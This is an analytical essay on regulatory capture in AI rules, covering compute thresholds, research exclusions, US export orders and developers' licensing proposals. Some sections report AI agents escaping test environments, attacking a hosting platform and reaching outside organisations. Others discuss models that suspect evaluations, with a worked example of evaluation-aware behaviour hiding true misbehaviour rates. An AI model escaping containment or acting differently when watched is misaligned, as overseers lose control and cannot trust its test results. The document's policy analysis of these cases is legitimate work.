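The US Commerce Department publishes totals of the export licence applications it approves and refuses, but American law generally keeps individual applications confidential. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the totals whether well-connected exporters do better than equally deserving ones without connections. The totals also leave out companies that officials discouraged from applying, as happened with encryption in the 1990s.

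### What the same tests would find in a guardian's exemptions

The studies that found influence relied on large samples. A researcher comparing two equal groups would need about 1,400 requests in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between approval rates of 14.6 and 18.5 per cent. A guardian's listing body might decide a few dozen requests in a decade, which is far too few for such a test.

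Suppose the body that grants exemptions receives 20 requests from laboratories with ties to its members and 20 equally strong requests from other laboratories. It grants nine of the insiders' requests and three of the outsiders'. The insiders' approval rate is three times as high, but Fisher's exact test, a standard statistical test, would not rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. With three outsiders' requests granted, the result would be significant only if the body granted at least ten of the insiders'. If the body kept refused requests secret, nobody outside it could run the test.

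Influence over exemptions might be stronger with a guardian AI than in any of these studies. The tariff exclusions were worth perhaps tens of millions of dollars each, and a company gained little by pressing hard for any one of them. Permission to build the guardian's successor could be worth more than all of them combined, so an applicant could afford to spend far more to get it.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's best comparison was between patent examiners who later joined a firm and examiners who did not, which was possible because thousands of people made separate decisions. A listing body that decided everything as a single group would also rule out this comparison. If all its members favoured the guardian's builders, the builders' high approval rate would look the same as that of an excellent applicant.

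A guardian might make merit easier to measure. If it estimated every project's danger before the listing body decided, researchers would have the figure that the tariff and refinery studies lacked. They could ask why the body had licensed a project with an estimated 1 per cent risk of catastrophe but refused one with 0.5 per cent. The comparison would be fair only if the body had not shaped the estimates, for example by choosing which benefits the guardian should subtract from the risk.

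All these methods also start from a list of exemption requests. If the listing body worded the threat definition so that it excluded the builders' work, the builders would never need to request an exemption, and a study of exemptions would leave them out.

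## Thresholds and exemptions in AI rules now in use

Governments and companies already apply definitions, thresholds and exemptions to the most capable AI models. None of their rules stops dangerous AI everywhere, as a guardian would, and most only require developers to test their models, manage the risks and report accidents. The rules show who sets these terms and how quickly those people can change them, but they are too new to show who will gain in the long run. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules on these models began that August.

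### Two compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on that figure in December 2023, while developers were lobbying them. Few models had reached it at the time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises the extra duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against cyberattack.

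If a model is over the threshold, its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The system resembles a list with a catch-all clause, except that the Commission can release models as well as add them. The Commission must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk, so a rival could notice that one was missing but might not learn which argument the developer had used to keep it off.

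Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The extra time favours developers who released models early, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date favours nuclear-weapon states, but this advantage lasts only until the 2027 deadline.

California's SB 53 uses the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, 10^26 operations, and adds a revenue threshold. A developer over the compute threshold must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks only if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Suppose two laboratories each train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and one has $600 million in sales while the other has $100 million in sales and $5 billion from investors. Only the first must publish a framework, although the models may be equally dangerous. Sparing small firms the cost of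 compliance is a reasonable aim, but revenue is a poor measure of size in an industry where companies can spend billions before they sell much.

Both laws also contain exemptions for governments. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a system that a company also sells to civilians, but it would not cover a version that only an army used, and outsiders might never learn that such a version existed. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

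### Why the numbers go out of date

A compute threshold goes out of date, much as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that trend continued, a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later, or 1.7 × 10^24 at the slow end of the range. A developer could then match the models that had worried the European negotiators while staying well below their threshold.

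As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary commercial models also exceed the threshold, even though they are far behind the best ones. A threshold that isn't updated can therefore be too loose for developers with efficient methods and too strict for everyone else.

### Choosing what to count

Developers can also meet or miss a threshold by choosing which operations to count. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model). SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data.

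Suppose a developer uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the main training run, 0.1 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning and 0.3 × 10^26 on generating data. The European method counts all three, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A narrow reading of the Californian method leaves out data generation, for a total of 0.9 × 10^26, which is under the state's threshold. A court might read the law more broadly, but until one does, the developer's own lawyers will decide how to read it.

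Neither law counts the computation a model uses when it answers a question. Many models do better when they reason for longer before answering, so a developer can make a finished model more capable without adding to its total training computation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. A guardian with sensors in every data centre could easily verify such claims, but somebody would still have to tell it which computing operations to count.

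### Whether the research exclusion covers an escape

The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" on models that developers have not yet put on the market or into service. Its drafters presumably considered this exclusion harmless because a model in a laboratory could do little to anyone outside.

In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards from its models while training and experimenting with them. If so, the European exclusion covers models at the stage when they are least restrained.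 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission has been more cautious in public, saying only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

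Some lawyers think the Commission has no case. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development.

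Officials and people close to the case have offered at least three ways around this argument:

- The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this testing, might count as placing it on the market. That would remove much of the exclusion, because laboratories use new models themselves before they sell them.
- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Nearly all testing would stay exempt until it caused harm.
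- People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to collect data. An unplanned escape does not closely match that definition, so Scannell probably has the better argument on the wording alone. The Commission's position fits the Act's purpose better, since an exclusion for contained experiments has little justification once containment has failed.

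Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exclusion. He told MLex that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". Until the Commission publishes an interpretation, it can adjust the scope of the exclusion when it chooses whom to investigate. It has treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike so far, so this case is not evidence of a double standard.

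There is also little reason to suspect that a developer designed the exclusion for this purpose. Scannell himself said that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. The technology changed, and an ordinary research exemption came to cover one of the most dangerous things a laboratory does. A guardian's exemption for "safety research" could widen in the same way without anyone amending it.

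California's laws leave less room for this argument. SB 53 applies to developers as soon as they begin training a frontier model. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries. The attorney general's complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which have no compute threshold or research exclusion.

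### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The leading developers also write their own risk thresholds, run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

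Outside review can show how much such a judgement depends on evidence the public lacks. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, possibly for good security reasons, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

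Test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion, but a simple example shows what would follow if one did. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test cases, the measured rate is 1.36 per cent:

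0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36

If the model is suspicious in only 20 per cent of real cases, the true rate is 8.2 per cent. The model would still pass a 2 per cent threshold, even though nobody had altered the threshold or falsified a result. A guardian that enforced limits based on such tests would inherit the error.

Anthropic also grants exemptions. According to its November 2026 announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. The aim is sensible, because a hospital's security team may need help that would be dangerous in general use. But a private company decides which applicants receive the exemption, and some of them may compete with its customers or partners. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires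 Anthropic to publish its refusals.

Regulators may have to ask for access too. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that officials had learned of one agent's escape "from a corporate blog".

### An order to one company

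On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order applied "whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

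The order came without warning in a secret letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Anthropic's account, as reported by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, is that the government acted because of a possible way to get around the safeguards on some of Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not supplied detailed written support for its position. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

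The order was also hard to reconcile with the department's earlier reading of its own rules. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had said in several advisory opinions that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or receive controlled technology (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). It remained unsettled whether sending a question to an AI model abroad and getting an answer counts as an export.

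Anthropic said that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every developer, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic was alleging a double standard, and it had an obvious interest in doing so. The government may have singled out Anthropic because only its models had the flaw. The order may also have reflected the company's bad relations with the administration, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become what Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls a "MAGA bogeyman". To distinguish between these explanations, an investigator would need to know whether other companies' models had comparable flaws and what officials did about them.

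### The chip rule on remote computing

American export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. It filed a rule narrowing this exemption on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Commerce Department did not give notice or invite comments beforehand. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

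*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to the bureau itself. The bureau did not explain why they had taken over the drafting. The NSA's influence on the earlier encryption rules was much harder to trace.

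Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau, or in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This measure is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations. For training a new model from scratch, this is a much tighter limit than Europe's.

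Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on what counts as one data centre. The rule adds together sites that are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose an operator provides 8 million units to Chinese customers at each of two sites. If the sites are linked, the total is 16 million and the exporter needs a licence, but if the operator separates them, each is below the threshold. Separation may make it harder to train one large model, which is presumably why the rule makes this distinction, but Chinese customers can still use the same number of chips.

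The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that those countries posed a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. A locally owned data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for chips that an identical American-owned one can buy without a licence. An American parent may be easier to police, but the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals.

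Other chip rules had moved in the opposite direction within the previous two years:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, but left most of it on the books until the November 2026 rule removed it. For 18 months, anyone who read only the regulations would have misunderstood what the government was enforcing.
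- In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. A rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie). The chips must first pass tests in the United States, where they would presumably incur a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The government therefore earns money when it approves an export.
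- Guidance in May 2026 allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define the term.

There may be good reasons for each change, but together they show how easily one government can tighten and loosen a threat definition while the technology and the main rival stay the same. A guardian would enforce whichever definition was current, so a company that knew the next one in advance could gain a great deal.

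### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire or admit an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

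The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Without a public body to appoint the auditors, each company would presumably choose and pay its own. The auditors report to the company's board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish what they find. METR's review shows that an outside evaluator can contradict the company it examines, but METR's criticism mattered to outsiders because METR published it.

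The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which makes them a kind of listing body for themselves. They know the technology better than almost anyone, and three of them had just disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, so they have practical reasons to want good standards. They also share an interest in standards that none of them finds too expensive, which is the pattern Carpenter and Moss expect from cultural capture. The accord allows that governments might later turn the measures into law, and the six companies' existing standards would then be the obvious starting point. Basu reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

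### Who can move each boundary

| Boundary | Who can change it | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's 10^25 threshold | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | A published legal act |
| The EU's research exclusion | The Parliament and member states can rewrite it; the Commission interprets it, subject to the EU's courts | Amendments, guidelines and judgments, but not every decision to leave a company alone |
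| SB 53's compute and revenue limits | California's legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 | A public bill and recorded votes |
| A developer's own risk thresholds | The developer | For large developers under SB 53, the new framework and a justification within 30 days |
| Access to Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | The general terms, but not necessarily who applied and failed |
| An order like that of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Possibly nothing, unless the company or a leak reveals it |
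| The chip rule | The Commerce Department, in this case on instructions from the Treasury and the National Security Council | The published rule, but not individual licence applications |
| The White House Accord | The signatories | Whatever they choose to publish |

The boundaries that take longest to change are the easiest to monitor. California's legislature has to debate a new threshold in public, while the Commerce Department changed who could use two AI models by issuing a single letter. Some fast way to make changes is probably unavoidable, because a newly discovered flaw could do serious harm before any legislature met, and a guardian's listing body would also need a fast way to act.

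The public learned of the June order within hours because Anthropic's customers lost service and the company had good reason to complain. A secret letter allowing one laboratory to continue a forbidden project would disrupt no one's service, and the laboratory would have no reason to disclose it.

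## Interviews and lobbying records: whether developers' support for AI licensing was capture

Several leading AI developers have asked governments for stricter rules. Some of their proposals amount to licensing, in which a company needs official permission before it trains or releases a highly capable model. The licensing agency would do much the same job as a guardian's listing body, because it would decide which projects were too dangerous to go ahead. Critics suspect that the developers want licensing in order to keep competitors out.

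That suspicion can be partly tested, because companies have said publicly what they want and journalists have obtained some of the requests those companies made in private.

### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of powerful models. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that he proposed licences and tests before release. He wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. According to GeekWire, he said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Such a licence would burden OpenAI first, but it might also discourage a smaller company from growing into a rival.

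Two months later, 24 researchers set out the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and policy researchers. They discussed requiring a licence to release a model and possibly also to develop one, since thieves could steal a model before its release and a company could do harm by using it internally. They thought licensing was suitable only for the most dangerous work and might be excessive for the models of 2023.

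Anderljung and colleagues warned in the paper that companies may capture regulators who know much less than the companies do, and that even expert regulation can strengthen established firms. They suggested involving many interest groups, making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and subsidising smaller developers' compliance costs. The warning is some evidence of good faith, though weak. People planning to capture a regulator would have little reason to publicise the danger, but a warning is easy to make and doesn't commit anyone to acting on it.

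### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

OpenAI had already asked European officials privately for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI objected to wording in the draft AI Act that might have classed all its general-purpose models as "high risk", making them subject to strict transparency and human oversight requirements. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment about AI-generated text and images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions that a person would then check.

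The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 matched much of what OpenAI had asked for. It omitted the amendment, did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and exempted systems that only assist human decisions. It also put "foundation models" in a separate category, which OpenAI supported, and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights.

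Chander's remark is accurate about the text but doesn't show that OpenAI caused the result. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and lawmakers could reasonably think that a model's risk depends on its use. The Parliament's text was also only a negotiating position, and the final Act added extra duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented at policymakers' request.

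OpenAI's public and private positions could also be consistent, because a company may want licences for the few most powerful models and still object to a high-risk label on every general-purpose one. But Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought the company boasted to politicians about its safety measures and refused when anyone tried to make them a legal minimum.

### Positions on state laws

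California's SB 1047 gave developers a chance to support binding rules in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and could have been sued if the models caused catastrophic harm. The bill did not require a licence, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove a proposed state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. Once the legislature had made many of Anthropic's requested changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

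Altman had also changed his mind about licensing. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California passed in 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to let companies comply by joining European or federal arrangements. Anthropic also opposed a White House-backed plan to suspend state AI laws for ten years, calling it "too blunt", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision.

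### A power to block models

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted more than disclosure. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the US government be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In an essay of the same name, Amodei compared such models to aircraft, which need official approval before they carry passengers. He wanted the power limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism.

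Within about five weeks, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had published proposals too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares them by the existing institution that each man took as a model:

| Proposer | Model | Who would run it | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency | Block a release from the start |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Review models voluntarily at first, with the option of compulsory rules later |
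| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | Certify countries and companies, and limit access to models and markets |

The design of an oversight body affects its risk of capture. Under Hassabis's plan, the companies would pay for the body that judged them. Amodei's agency would depend less on the industry's money but would give one government control over which models anyone could release.

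The companies also had a new reason to want formal rules that summer, because the government had begun restricting models case by case. It had suspended access to two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to delay a wide release of GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had paid for a campaign of deregulation now wanted a formal framework. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company in that position might support a licensing law simply because it preferred published criteria to unspecified ones.

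### Amodei's autumn proposals

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing faster than people could make it safe. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. The coordination among developers would include limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

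Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The leading companies would therefore need the state's power to coerce, the main prize in Stigler's theory, to make such an agreement legal and binding. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage. That is a good reason to coordinate if the danger is real, but members of a cartel gain the same protection when they agree to stop competing on an expensive feature.

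Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes the speed limit as a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one.

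Parekh (2026), in the technology-business newsletter *AI*, calls the combination of testing and pacing "close to a license to train". As Parekh explains it, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release. In September Amodei had considered limiting the computation used for research into new abilities, but he now preferred to block models that reached a capability threshold without safety and security to match.

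This threshold works like a ban with a licensed exemption. A developer may exceed the limit if the agency accepts its safeguards, so much of the agency's power would lie in deciding which safeguards were good enough. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secretive decisions. He also wanted federal law to leave states free to do more in most areas, and said compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits.

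David Sacks, the Trump adviser, quickly called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. Terry (2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic in the National Review article *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that OpenAI named no government role or means of enforcement.

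### What interviews and press counts can establish

Two research projects have looked for capture in AI policy more systematically. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy, asking which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to bring them about, and how. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

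Fifteen of the 17 interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned the status officials attach to industry figures, and seven the media.

These numbers reflect what informed people were concerned about in 2024 but don't measure how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The seventeen experts were not randomly selected, and they would probably seldom mention a method of influence that leaves few traces. They also could not assess the 2026 proposals, which came after the interviews.

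For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 news articles. They used the first 25 articles to check the list and the other 75, all from Reuters, to count how often each mechanism appeared. They found 249 instances across all 100 articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and what they call "elusion of law", such as contested readings of copyright or privacy law. Companies and officials most often justified these practices by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

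Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News reports could not be used to measure this, because they cover only what journalists notice and editors print. Suppose companies run 50 public campaigns and 500 private ones, and reporters cover one in ten of the public campaigns but only one in a hundred of the private ones. Reporters would then cover five of each, although private campaigns were ten times as common. The study's categories are also broad. For example, a company that stretches copyright law may be breaking the law without influencing lawmakers.

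Both projects point mostly to influence that weakens rules. Anyone who cites them as evidence that developers' support for licensing was capture has to explain why the same industry would seek a strict rule here.

### The money behind lighter rules

Part of the explanation is that the industry is divided. Birhane and colleagues describe a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Axios reports that this fund, Leading the Future, had $31 million in mid-2026, after transferring $20 million to affiliated groups. The fund says it supports "a strong and thoughtful national regulatory framework". More than 170 Democratic organisers and campaign workers asked their party's leaders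 to refuse its money.

Anthropic spends on politics too. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, lists it with Meta and OpenAI among the companies trying to influence AI rules this way. Spending on both sides makes it harder to attribute a law to either side or to treat "the industry" as one interest group.

### The case that licensing would shut out rivals

Sacks has made the capture charge since October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes a fuller version, in which he held the company "principally responsible" for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports his later argument that an approval agency would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage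 against China. The DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, is known for its queues.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification. If compliance cost $50 million a year regardless of company size, it would take less than 0.1 per cent of revenue at Anthropic's reported annual revenue rate of $65 billion, but 10 per cent at a company with revenue of $500 million.

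Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could fare even worse under licensing. Amodei argues that a developer who has released a model's weights can no longer withdraw access or update its safeguards. An agency that required developers to keep that ability would in effect ban the most capable open models, however low its fees were. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so they would gain customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would also be a "big problem" for research.

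Sacks also objects, regardless of who profits, that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". A licensing agency would let a few people decide who may build it, a concern close to Tabarrok's warning about the prize of controlling the filter.

### Amodei's defence

In August 2026 Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anthropic's June framework covers a developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

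His claim is plausible for the speed limit. Suppose a leading laboratory is 180 days ahead of a smaller one and must wait 75 days before using each new model to help build the next. If the smaller laboratory is exempt, it could gain up to 75 days with each generation and catch up within three generations. If both must wait, the gap stays the same. But an exemption based on capability would end as the smaller laboratory caught up, so the rule would help it approach the leader more than overtake it.

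The June thresholds also protect some competitors better than others. A start-up that spends $300 million a year on research is exempt, but a challenger with almost no sales and $1.5 billion of research spending is covered once its model exceeds 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 has a revenue test that would spare this challenger its main duties. Anthropic's version is better for safety, but it also burdens the kind of newcomer that could threaten Anthropic and mostly exempts companies that an established developer has little reason to fear.

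Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open compared with frontier laboratories. Losing two restaurants to a new rule would make no difference to diners, while losing two frontier AI developers could remove much of the competition.

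### Critics who want rules from somebody else

Other critics support regulation but don't want companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says. Karpf objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted. A company that has already paid for a practice loses little when the law requires it, while its rivals face a new cost.

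Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry", just as players should not referee their own match (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). Even a well-meaning company would tend to favour the hazards, tests and safeguards it already knows, and its sincerity might make this bias harder for officials to see.

Leahy's principle is hard to apply strictly, because the companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. It makes more sense as a limit on who decides than on who may give evidence. The improvised system of 2026 was also subject to industry influence. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, Amazon took its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which few start-ups could do.

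### Four tests of the charge

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof raises four questions about licensing: did developers seek the rule, would they gain from it, does it depart from the public interest, and did governments adopt it because of the developers?

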